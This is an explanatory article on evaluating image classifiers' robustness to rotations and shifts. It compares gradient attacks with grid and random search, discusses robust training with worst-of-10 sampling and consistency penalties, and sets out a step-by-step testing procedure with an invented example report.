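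### When does a gradient help?

The number of parameters determines whether a grid search is feasible, but it doesn't by itself determine whether gradient attacks work. Gradient attacks did well with two parameters for brightness and contrast, outperformed random search per iteration with six for object pose, and did poorly with three for rotation and shifts.

The shape of the landscape explains these cases better than dimension does. In *TSS*, the gradient helped far more with brightness and contrast than with rotation, although both attacks had at most two parameters, so dimension can't account for the difference. Smoothness seems to, but this is an inference because *TSS* didn't measure the landscapes.

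A very wide allowed range can make failures so common that any search finds one, as happened when Alcorn and colleagues let objects turn freely. A wide range also gives a gradient search more low peaks to get stuck on, but the evidence for this is weaker, since Theau and Ducoffe's gradient attack did no better than random search even with a 2° limit.

These experiments differ in their models, ranges and budgets all at once. A cleaner test would start with rotation alone, add shifts, scaling and shear one at a time, and give every search the same number of forward passes at each stage. At six parameters, running the grid on even 500 images would take one graphics card two weeks.

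## What happens when defences are trained or compared with the weaker gradient attack?

A weak attack can make the wrong defence look best. Yang and colleagues tested three kinds of CIFAR-10 network with a gradient attack and with a grid, and the kind that did best on the grid came last under the gradient attack. Yet the same attack works well in training when combined with a penalty for changed predictions. It produced more robust networks than training on the worst of ten random transformations, though nobody seems to have established why.

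### Training on the worst case

Robust training adjusts the network's weights W to lower the loss on the worst transformation of each training image, instead of on the image itself:

$$\min_W\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta u,\,\delta v,\,\theta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(W;\,T(x;\delta u,\delta v,\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's search. Because the weights change during training, the program has to repeat the search every time it uses an image. With the 775-point grid, each image would need 775 forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each. If both kinds of pass take the same compute, a one-hour training run would take 16 days.

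Engstrom and colleagues therefore use worst-of-10 training, which trains on whichever of ten random transformations of each image has the highest loss. This makes training about six times slower. The table compares the results, in percent, with those of random augmentation over the same range of transformations.

| Dataset | Natural, random augmentation | Natural, worst-of-10 | Grid, standard training | Grid, random augmentation | Grid, worst-of-10 |
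|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.53 | 99.48 | 26.02 | 95.79 | 97.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.02 | 91.34 | 2.80 | 58.90 | 69.17 |
| ImageNet | 65.96 | 76.14 | 31.42 | 32.90 | 52.76 |

On ImageNet, random augmentation raises grid accuracy by only 1.5 points and lowers natural accuracy by ten. Worst-of-10 training raises grid accuracy by 21 points without reducing natural accuracy. Its higher natural accuracy explains only part of its lead in grid accuracy. The randomly augmented network stays correct across the whole grid for 50% of the unmodified images it labels correctly, compared with 69% for the worst-of-10 network.

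Engstrom and colleagues also had the network classify several slightly rotated and shifted copies of the image at test time and output the most frequent label. Together with worst-of-10 training, this vote brings worst-case accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

Other researchers adopted worst-of-10. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) uses it for rotations and shifts on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) trains with it and with single random transformations, and tests on the same 775-point grid.

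Engstrom and colleagues conjecture that training with a more reliable search for the worst case would produce even better networks. They doubt that gradient methods can provide such a search, because they make weak attacks. Yang and colleagues tested this by training networks with both kinds of search.

### A penalty for changed predictions

Most of the networks in that study also had an extra term in their training loss, which grows when the prediction for a transformed image x′ differs from the prediction for the original x. In one version, the program minimises

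$$\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)+\lambda\,\max_{x'}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x'),\,f(x)\big)$$

where f gives the predicted probabilities and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two lists of probabilities p and q is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p,q)=\sum_j p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

and it is zero only if they are equal. Suppose there are two labels, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 after a rotation. Both predictions are right, but the penalty is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or 0.31. If the probability only slips to 0.88, the penalty is 0.002.

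Another version penalises the squared distance between the two sets of label scores. It searches for the transformation with the highest classification loss, whereas the version with the KL penalty searches for the one that changes the prediction most.

Yang and colleagues justify the penalty with a theorem. A model is invariant if it gives the same output for every allowed version of a picture. Under the theorem, if the available models include all the invariant ones, any model that minimises the worst-case loss is invariant, so requiring invariance excludes none of the models with the lowest worst-case loss. A second theorem shows that invariance need not reduce natural accuracy, provided that rotating or shifting a picture adds no information about its label.

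Both results assume unlimited data. In practice, training on the worst of ten transformations with a KL penalty raised natural accuracy on SVHN from 95.48% to 96.13%, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 92.11% to 90.41%. Yang and colleagues attribute the gain on SVHN to the fact that house numbers already appear at various angles in photographs.

### Which network looks best?

Yang and colleagues trained three kinds of network on images from the gradient attack, then tested each against that attack and against grid search. The first kind was also trained on unmodified images, the second only on attacked images, and the third on both, with the score penalty added. The figures are accuracies in percent.

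| Dataset | Training images | Natural | Gradient attack | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Mixed | 96.27 | 95.26 | 84.81 |
| SVHN | Attacked only | 96.06 | 95.46 | 87.29 |
| SVHN | Mixed, with penalty | 96.30 | 95.92 | 92.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixed | 92.19 | 88.84 | 64.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Attacked only | 91.83 | 89.87 | 69.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixed, with penalty | 89.70 | 88.15 | 77.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixed | 71.11 | 65.01 | 33.40 |
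| CIFAR-100 | Attacked only | 68.87 | 65.56 | 37.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixed, with penalty | 68.44 | 66.04 | 52.58 |

On CIFAR-10, someone who relied on the gradient attack would choose the network trained only on attacked images, whose accuracy under grid search is eight points below that of the best network. On the other two datasets, the networks rank in the same order under both attacks, but the differences between them nearly vanish under the gradient attack. The best and worst CIFAR-100 networks are 19 points apart under grid search and one point apart under the gradient attack.

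On CIFAR-10, the penalised network, which is the best of the three, is certainly not first under the gradient attack and is probably last. Its 88.15% is clearly below the 89.87% of the network trained only on attacked images. It is also 0.69 points below the remaining network's 88.84%, but that gap is only about two standard errors, if the uncertainties in the results table are standard errors.

The gradient attack misranks the networks because it lowers accuracy so little that the result mostly reflects natural accuracy, which is lowest for the penalised CIFAR-10 network. The three networks' accuracies drop by 3.35, 1.96 and 1.55 points from their natural values, and ranking the networks by these drops gives the same order as grid search. The same holds on SVHN and CIFAR-100. The attack's results therefore reflect some real differences in robustness, but differences in natural accuracy can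 easily outweigh them.

This comparison may be unfair to gradient attacks. Yang and colleagues report training with an attack that takes five steps from a random start, each of 0.3° and 0.03 pixels. Even at full length, these steps move the image at most 1.5° and 0.15 pixels along each axis from its starting point, in a range 60° and 6 pixels wide. They give no separate setting for the test. If they used the same one, the attack was little more than a random transformation, and far weaker than the 200-step attack of Engstrom and colleagues. All the networks had also trained against this attack, which would make it look weaker still.

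The misranking also occurs with more than five steps. In Engstrom and colleagues' results, the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network looks slightly better than the standard one after 200 gradient steps, but is 25 points worse on the grid. On CIFAR-10, the standard network instead looks 29 points better than the ℓ∞-trained one under the gradient attack, but is slightly worse on the grid.

### Why does a weak attack train well?

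Training also needs a search, and one would expect a search that misses most failures to train networks poorly. The table gives the grid accuracy of networks trained with different searches and penalties. Networks in the rows without a penalty were trained on transformed images only.

| Dataset | Penalty | One random | Worst-of-10 | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | None | 82.60 | 90.35 | 87.29 |
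| SVHN | Scores | 90.48 | 92.17 | 92.42 |
| SVHN | KL | 90.69 | 92.27 | 92.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 58.29 | 71.17 | 69.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scores | 71.97 | 75.89 | 77.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | KL | 73.50 | 77.34 | 78.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 28.53 | 38.21 | 37.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scores | – | 49.30 | 52.58 |

Without a penalty, training with worst-of-10 produces a more robust network than training with the gradient attack on all three datasets. Adding a penalty reverses this in every row, though the difference on SVHN is only a few tenths of a percentage point. A few CIFAR-10 figures differ slightly in the proceedings version of Yang and colleagues' paper (77.18% instead of 77.34% for worst-of-10 with the KL penalty), but the order is the same.

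Given the stated step sizes, the table's "one random" and "gradient attack" columns should differ only by an extra rotation of at most 1.5° and a shift of at most 0.15 pixels, which together move the middle of an image edge by about half a pixel. Yet on CIFAR-10, grid accuracy is 5 to 11 points higher in the "gradient attack" column. Either half a pixel matters a great deal in training, or the steps were longer than the paper states.

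Yang and colleagues call the result interesting but do not discuss it further. A conference reviewer complained that their paper has very little discussion of its empirical results on the penalties. Some explanations can be checked against the published figures.

The gain isn't an artifact of gradient masking, because the grid doesn't use gradients. A larger compute budget doesn't explain it either. Five gradient steps take about as much compute as 10 to 15 forward passes, and doubling the random draws to 20 raises grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 77.34% to 77.52% with the KL penalty, and from 75.89% to 76.72% with the score penalty. Both are still below the gradient attack's results.

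Training on the worst of 20 draws does slightly better than training on the worst of 10. This also counts against the idea that worst-of-10 trains too much on extreme transformations and neglects moderate ones. If that were the problem, worst-of-20 should do worse, because it would concentrate on the extremes even more.

With the score penalty, both searches maximise classification loss and the gradient attack still does better, so a difference in objective can't be the reason either.

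The tuning of λ is more suspect, because Yang and colleagues chose λ by grid accuracy on the test set, which inflates the accuracy of every network trained with a penalty. That includes the networks trained with worst-of-10, so the tuning would explain the gradient attack's lead only if they had tuned λ more thoroughly for that attack. The finding that a penalty works better than none is more reliable, since it holds over a wide range of λ.

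The theorem suggests why a weak search might be good enough. Without a penalty, the network learns little from an easy transformation because its loss is already low, but with a penalty, any transformation that changes the output is useful, even if the predicted label stays correct. Consistent with this, a single random transformation with the KL penalty gives 73.50% on CIFAR-10, more than worst-of-10 gives without the penalty. This explains a smaller gap between strong and weak searches, but not why the weak search does better.

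The most plausible conjecture for this is that short climbs smooth the loss. A climb from a random start ends a little way up the nearest bump in the loss, and training there flattens the bump. Each time the image comes up, the climb starts somewhere else, so training gradually smooths the whole range, including narrow peaks that ten random draws would usually miss. Yang and colleagues plotted which rotations fool some of their networks on 100 CIFAR-10 images, and the failures were less fragmented for networks with the score penalty than for those with mixed training and no penalty. But they trained the plotted networks with random searches, not with the gradient attack, so the conjecture remains untested. Replacing each climb with a random nudge of the same size would show whether the direction of the gradient matters.

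Barbany Mayor found another weaker attack that works about as well for training. He used a simple evolution strategy that keeps the worst transformation found so far for each image, draws a new candidate near it, and replaces it with the candidate if that is at least as bad for the classifier. The strategy draws from a wider range after a success and a narrower one after a failure.

Ten evaluations of this search left a standard MNIST network with 37.61% accuracy, against 27.19% for worst-of-10. Training with the search gave a grid accuracy of 86.24%, against 87.16% for training with worst-of-10. The attack comparison understates the search's strength in training, where it carries over each image's worst transformation from one pass through the data to the next. With 50 evaluations per image, training with the search reached 90.08% but took about five times as long, and Barbany Mayor didn't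 train with worst-of-50 for comparison. He reports a spread of 0.00 between three random seeds for every grid figure, which is hard to believe, so a one-point difference means little.

With all six affine parameters, training with the evolution strategy became unreliable. Two of its three runs came close to worst-of-10 training, with 71.41% accuracy compared with 75.91% when the attacker also used ten random draws, but the third did much worse. CMA-ES, the more elaborate evolutionary search, had only 12 evaluations per image. Training with its main version left the network at 9.80% accuracy even on unmodified digits, which is no better than guessing.

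## How should robustness to a few transformation parameters be tested?

To test a classifier on rotations and shifts, evaluators should run a grid search, refine the grid until accuracy stops falling, and then try random points between the grid points. A gradient attack is useful only as a supplement, started from the worst points the other searches found. The main published guidance on robustness testing accepts brute force for rotations, but some of its general checks assume that gradient attacks are the strongest. Several studies still use only gradients to search for worst-case rotations.

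### Settings to fix before the search

Robust accuracy is meaningful only once the evaluator has fixed the allowed transformations, and the limits should come from the classifier's intended use where possible. Theau and Ducoffe based their limits on aircraft bank angles, which reach up to 5° in ordinary crosswinds and light turbulence, reach 10° to 15° in heavy turbulence, and rarely exceed 30° in airliners. They tested six limits between 2° and 30°, so readers can find the result for the conditions that concern them.

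A person should also look at some images at the extremes of the range. If the limits allowed a half turn, a 6 would become a 9, and the classifier would be right to change its label.

Grid accuracy can drop sharply if the corners that rotation leaves empty are filled one way in training and another way in testing. Engstrom and colleagues trained a network with black or mirrored filling chosen at random for each image, and it roughly matched the better result for each test filling. Evaluators who don't know which filling will be used in practice should test both. If the original photographs are larger than the classifier's input, rotating them before cropping can avoid the need for filling.

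The interpolation method should also stay the same throughout, and the program should rotate and shift the original image in one operation, because repeated interpolation adds blur. A quick check is to run the unmodified images through the same code with all parameters at zero, which must give the natural accuracy.

### The search step by step

For one rotation angle and two shifts, the procedure works like this:

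1. Run a grid of 5 × 5 × 31 points on every test image, and store the margin, the correct label's lead, at each point.
2. Halve the spacing along every axis and try the new points on the images that have survived so far. Repeat until a refinement lowers accuracy by less than a chosen tolerance, such as one percentage point.
3. Try 1,000 random transformations on each surviving image.
4. On the images that still survive, start short gradient attacks from the five points with the lowest margins. Count a success if any step fools the classifier.
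5. Count an image as robust only if every search failed on it. Report the accuracy after each search and the number of times it called the model.

The grid comes first because it is the strongest search with three parameters and needs little tuning. Running it to the end, instead of stopping at the first failure, also gives the average accuracy and the accuracy at every smaller limit on the grid. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends plotting accuracy against the size of the allowed change. One grid run is enough for this plot because the evaluator can leave out the points beyond each smaller limit, whereas an attack that maximises the loss within fixed limits usually has to run again for each one.

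Halving the grid spacing keeps all the old points, so accuracy can only fall or stay the same. The three shift and angle grids then have 775, 4,941 and 34,969 points. A small drop after one halving doesn't guarantee a small drop after the next, so random points are a useful second check. If at least 0.3% of the allowed transformations fool the classifier on an image, 1,000 random draws will miss them all at most 5% of the time. Random points can also expose a classifier trained on the grid points.

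The gradient attack might find failure regions that are too small for the other searches to hit. Starting it where the margin is lowest leaves less margin to remove, and its steps should be smaller than the final grid spacing so that it doesn't jump over the failure. It should minimize the margin directly, since the cross-entropy is nearly flat when the classifier is confident. No published experiment seems to have measured how many more failures the gradient attack finds after a fine grid search, so evaluators with little compute can reasonably skip it.

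Running the later searches only on the images that the model still classifies correctly saves computation. *RobustBench* does the same for pixel attacks with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks in which each one runs only on the images where the earlier ones failed. With more transformation parameters, a search such as GeoRobust can replace the grid.

### An example report

Suppose a team will use a classifier only if it labels at least 70% of images correctly under every rotation of up to 30° and every shift of up to 3 pixels. The team tests the classifier on 1,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels. The numbers in this example are invented.

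| Test | Images tested | Model calls per image | Images still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified image | 1,000 | 1 | 910 |
| One random transformation | 1,000 | 1 | 780 |
| Gradient attack, one random start, 200 steps | 1,000 | 200 forward, 200 backward | 742 |
| Worst of ten random transformations | 1,000 | 10 | 551 |
| Grid of 775 points | 1,000 | 775 | 413 |
| Grid of 4,941 points | 413 | 4,166 new | 388 |
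| Grid of 34,969 points | 388 | 30,028 new | 381 |
| Random points | 381 | 1,000 | 378 |
| Gradient attack from the five worst points, 20 steps each | 378 | 100 forward, 100 backward | 376 |

The first four tests are independent of each other. In this example, the first grid fools the classifier on every image where any of those tests did, so none of the tests fools it on the 376 images in the last row.

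With only the gradient attack, the team would report a robust accuracy of 74.2% and accept the classifier. The full procedure gives 37.6%, so the team rejects the classifier. The rejection is well supported for these images because anyone can reproduce each failure by applying the recorded transformation. The gradient attack alone could not have supported acceptance in this way, because its 74.2% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If the full procedure had also given 74.2%, the team would have had much better evidence for accepting the classifier, but proof would still have required a certificate.

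The full procedure takes about 14.6 million forward passes, or about ten hours on one graphics card at the 2.5 milliseconds per pass that Wang and colleagues measured for a ResNet-50. The second refinement accounts for 80% of the passes and lowers accuracy by only 0.7 points. The first grid takes 32 minutes and already shows that the classifier fails, because 41.3% is far below the requirement. Refining matters more when the result is close to the requirement or when the team is comparing similar classifiers.

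The choice of test images also adds uncertainty. With 1,000 images, the standard error is about 1.5 points, more than the last three searches changed the result. Testing more images may therefore use the computation better than a fourth grid. Sampling error can make the classifier look better or worse than it is, but failures that the search misses always make it look better.

### What does published guidance recommend?

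Carlini and colleagues recommend rotations and translations as a test for defences that claim general robustness. They note that this attack can be run by brute force, so gradient masking does not affect it. Two of them, Dimitris Tsipras and Aleksander Mądry, also worked on the study by Engstrom and colleagues.

They advise against training on rotations when the test is meant to measure general robustness. A team that claims robustness to rotations specifically can train on them, but it should test with a different search from the one it trained with, because a defence can overfit to the training attack.

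Much of their other advice carries over. They want evaluators to count an image as fooled if any attack succeeds on it, and to report each attack's settings. They also suggest checking about a hundred images with a few hundred thousand random samples each. For rotations and shifts, 300,000 samples would probably find any failure that covers at least 0.001% of the range.

Doubling the number of gradient steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often can mislead an evaluator. An attack stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss gains nothing from more steps, so a weak attack can pass this check. Refining a grid is a better test of convergence because it tests transformations that the search hasn't tried.

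The checklist by Carlini and colleagues also recommends verifying that gradient attacks beat gradient-free ones. If gradient-free attacks do better, they treat this as strong evidence of gradient masking and a reason to improve the gradient attack. For rotations and translations, however, this result is normal and doesn't point to a faulty defence. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and warn against following it without thought.

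As of 2021, *RobustBench* had leaderboards for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes and for common corruptions such as noise and blur, but none for rotations and shifts. A limited search found no general guidance from 2025 or 2026 that covers them, though some may exist. The 2026 runway test by Theau and Ducoffe is a useful example. It compares the attacks at several rotation limits and at time budgets from 0.1 to 5 seconds per image, so the reader can see how much time each result took.

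Many evaluators will use an attack library such as Foolbox or the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox instead of writing their own search. Their reports should give the library's name and version, the type of search and the number of values tried per parameter, because a very coarse grid can be as misleading as a weak gradient attack.

### A contest with a grid attack

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in which classifiers must tell birds from bicycles. A classifier may abstain when unsure, but a single confident mistake on a clear picture means it loses. Before opening the contest to arbitrary attacks, the organisers held a warm-up with two pixel attacks and the rotation-and-translation attack of Engstrom and colleagues. The contest's code repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, specifies 1,000 spatial examples found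 by grid search.

Brown and colleagues built a worthless defence to show how easily one could do well in the warm-up. It adds random noise to the image and returns only zeros and ones instead of probabilities. The noise stops a pixel attack that moves along the boundary between two labels, and the rounding stops another that estimates gradients from the probabilities. They observe that such tricks can't stop the rotation attack, because it searches a grid by brute force. A developer could still fit a classifier to the grid, and Brown and colleagues expected many entries to overfit to the fixed attacks.

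In September 2018, the scoreboard listed a bird-or-bicycle ResNet with 99.5% accuracy on clean images and 45.2% under the grid attack. On a two-digit version of MNIST, an undefended network and one trained against pixel attacks both scored 100% on clean images and 0% under the grid attack. These scores are for 80% coverage, which lets a model abstain on a fifth of the images. A classifier can score 0% on a grid, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing once between two labels, because one wrong answer anywhere on the grid makes the whole image count as wrong.

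### What can gradient-only results show?

*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* changes an image's hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation one after another. For each change, the attack starts at a random value and takes up to ten gradient steps. It uses only the sign of the gradient, so every rotation step turns the image by the same angle until the rotation reaches its limit.

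On ImageNet, adding rotation to hue and saturation changes lowers the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 45.8% to 33.4%. The accuracy of a network trained on the combined attacks drops only from 48.2% to 44.5%. With all five changes, accuracy is 21.1% for the standard network and 38.9% for the one trained on the combined attacks.

These failures are real, so both final figures are valid upper bounds. The trained network's 18-point lead is less certain, because gradient attacks can rank networks in the wrong order. Its training also used a seven-step version of the test attack.

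Some of the paper's evidence doesn't depend on the gradient. For selected images, it plots the loss over the whole range of each parameter, and the trained network's curves are flatter and lower than the others. Each plot is a grid search over one parameter. Running the rotation search on the whole test set would have given a reliable measure of accuracy under rotation alone.

For the combined attack, a full grid over five parameters would take too long, but an evaluator could start the gradient steps from each of 31 angles. With ten steps per start, this takes 310 forward and 310 backward passes for one order of applying the changes. The gradient steps would then mainly adjust the colours, a task they are better suited to.

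The rankings in such studies need the same caution. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* compares ten models from *RobustBench* and finds a weak rank correlation, 0.36 to 0.38, between AutoAttack and the paper's combined attacks. It concludes that pixel attacks alone don't fully measure robustness. But the correlation between two versions of its own attack that order the changes differently is even lower, at 0.16. Ten models are too few for a precise correlation, but the ranking may depend on the search as well as on the allowed changes.

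*CARBEN* (2022), a companion leaderboard, reports that on ImageNet a network trained on combined attacks beats a pixel-trained one by 36.21% to 8.95% under the five changes, but loses by 20.94% to 28.94% under AutoAttack. The 27-point lead probably reflects a real difference in robustness, though a grid search over rotation would strengthen the evidence.

Sun and colleagues also use a gradient attack over six affine parameters to conclude that increasing robustness to pixel changes reduces robustness to rotations and shifts. They vary the attack's strength through the number of gradient steps, which confounds the size of the allowed change with the amount of searching. Engstrom and colleagues' grid search results support the trade-off on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

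### Average or worst case?

One objection to worst-case accuracy is that it overstates the real risk, because ordinary users don't search for the rotation that makes a classifier fail. Many studies report averages instead. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) moves ImageNet images across a grid of shifts and reports an average loss of accuracy, relative to the centred image, of 0.09 for a standard VGG16 network and 0.05 for a modified one.

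Two very different classifiers can have the same average accuracy. Suppose classifier A gets 10% of the images wrong under every transformation and the rest always right, while classifier B gets every image wrong under 10% of the transformations. Both average 90%, but worst-case accuracy is 90% for A and 0% for B. Retaking the photograph at another angle never corrects A's errors and usually corrects B's, but an attacker who can choose the angle can make B misclassify any image.

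The objection is right about accidental errors. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images with no known failure within the limits, not the share of users' photographs that will be classified correctly. But accuracy under uniformly random transformations doesn't measure that either, because people rarely hold a camera at 25°. Suppose the classifier in the example report has 90% accuracy within 6° of upright and 75% beyond. Uniform draws fall within 6° a fifth of the time, which gives the 78% in the table. If 90% of users' photographs are within 6°, the expected accuracy is 88.5%. An evaluator who has stored the grid results can calculate this without running the model again.

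Worst-case tests are more informative when someone may choose the transformation, or when even a rare error is unacceptable. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

Engstrom and colleagues found failures to be much more common than that. Ten transformations chosen without looking at the classifier's answers are enough to make the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks fail on more than half of the images. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that robustness to these transformations matters outside security too. Their rotations are drawn evenly from the full 30° range, so ten ordinary snapshots would probably cause fewer errors, but an attacker can use the whole range.
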